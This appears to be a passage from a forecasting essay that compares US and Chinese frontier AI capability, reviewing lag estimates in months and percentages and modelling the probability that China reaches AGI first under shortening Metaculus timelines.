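Most estimates of China's lag behind the United States that are given in months fall between three and eight. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into a single score, American companies have developed every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. In September 2026, Volz and Metz put the usual estimate among Western experts at around six months. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave about the same figure in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). All of these estimates are well above the roughly two months that Metaculus forecasters expected for the start of 2027.

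Estimates of how far a model trails the frontier can differ by several months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. DeepSeek estimated three to six months in its own paper, as CFR notes. Both have an interest in the result, but the choice of tests may explain much of the difference, since developers' models tend to do best on the public benchmarks the developers watch most closely.

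The estimated lag also depends on how it is measured. A new Chinese model usually scores somewhere between two older American ones. If those came out five and eight months before it, the lag could be put at five months or eight. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend to each country's models and compare the lines. Even then, the lag in months depends on the pace of progress. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by eight points on its index, or four months. At Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, that gap would be nearly seven months.

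The gap looks much smaller in reports that give it as a percentage. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed". R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and by March 2026 Anthropic's best model led by 2.7 per cent. Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent in October.

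A small percentage gap can still mean a lag of several months. GPT-5.2 scores about 152 on Epoch's index, and 3 per cent of that is 4.6 points, or about four months of progress at 14 points a year. The Stanford report and Epoch do disagree about whether a Chinese model has ever drawn level, and the answer depends on which tests count.

The gap also seems to be wider on some difficult tasks. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second on Artificial Analysis's general ranking in October 2026. But British and American government testers who examined its predecessor in July found it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks such as developing exploits (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Long, difficult tasks of this kind are probably a better guide to AGI than a general ranking.

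### From a lead to a probability

The earlier calculation for a two-month lead also works for other leads. If we ignore other countries and assume that the American lead when AGI arrives is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then China is first with probability Φ(−μ/σ), the chance that the lead is negative.

If the US lead over China has a mean of seven months and a standard deviation of nine, China is first with probability 22 per cent. If the mean is four months, that probability rises to 33 per cent. These inputs are invented, though the seven-month mean happens to match Epoch's average. Nobody has measured the standard deviation, which matters just as much. For the United States to have a 90 per cent chance of being first with a mean lead of seven months, the standard deviation could be no more than about five and a half months.

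Epoch's record could support a smaller figure, since the gap has never fallen below four months. But that record covers only about three years, during which the United States kept its advantage in chips, and AGI may be more than three years away. The normal curve probably also overstates China's chances, because it treats closing a four-month gap as no different from going from level to four months ahead. Distillation helps much more with catching up than with taking the lead.

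### Less time to catch up

In under a year, Metaculus's median date for general AI became more than two and a half years earlier. In late October 2025, the median on Anthony's question was June 2033. It was September 2032 on 15 March 2026, according to the copy saved as Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, and November 2030 by the middle of 2026. The expected wait fell from nearly eight years to a little over four.

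A shorter wait for AGI helps whoever is ahead, because the lead has less time to change. To show the size of this effect, the example assumes that the lead is seven months today and that its standard deviation grows with the square root of time, reaching nine months after four years. The last column also assumes that China gains a steady half a month a year. These numbers are also invented.

| Years until AGI | Standard deviation, months | China first, no trend | China first, steady gain |
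|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4 | 14% | 17% |
| 4 | 9.0 | 22% | 29% |
| 8 | 12.7 | 29% | 41% |

Cutting the time until AGI from eight years to four lowers China's chance by seven percentage points if there is no trend, and by twelve if China is steadily catching up. Other things being equal, a forecaster who has brought the AGI date forward by that much should now be more confident in the United States. Forecasts on the organisation question moved in that direction between November and the spring, but with so few readings this could be a coincidence.

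The effect of an earlier date may depend on why AGI is coming sooner. If the reason is that companies are building enormous data centres, the country with more chips benefits from both the shorter wait and its greater computing power. If the reason is that better algorithms have reduced the computing needed, a shortage of chips is less of an obstacle, and a team like DeepSeek's has a better chance than the table suggests.
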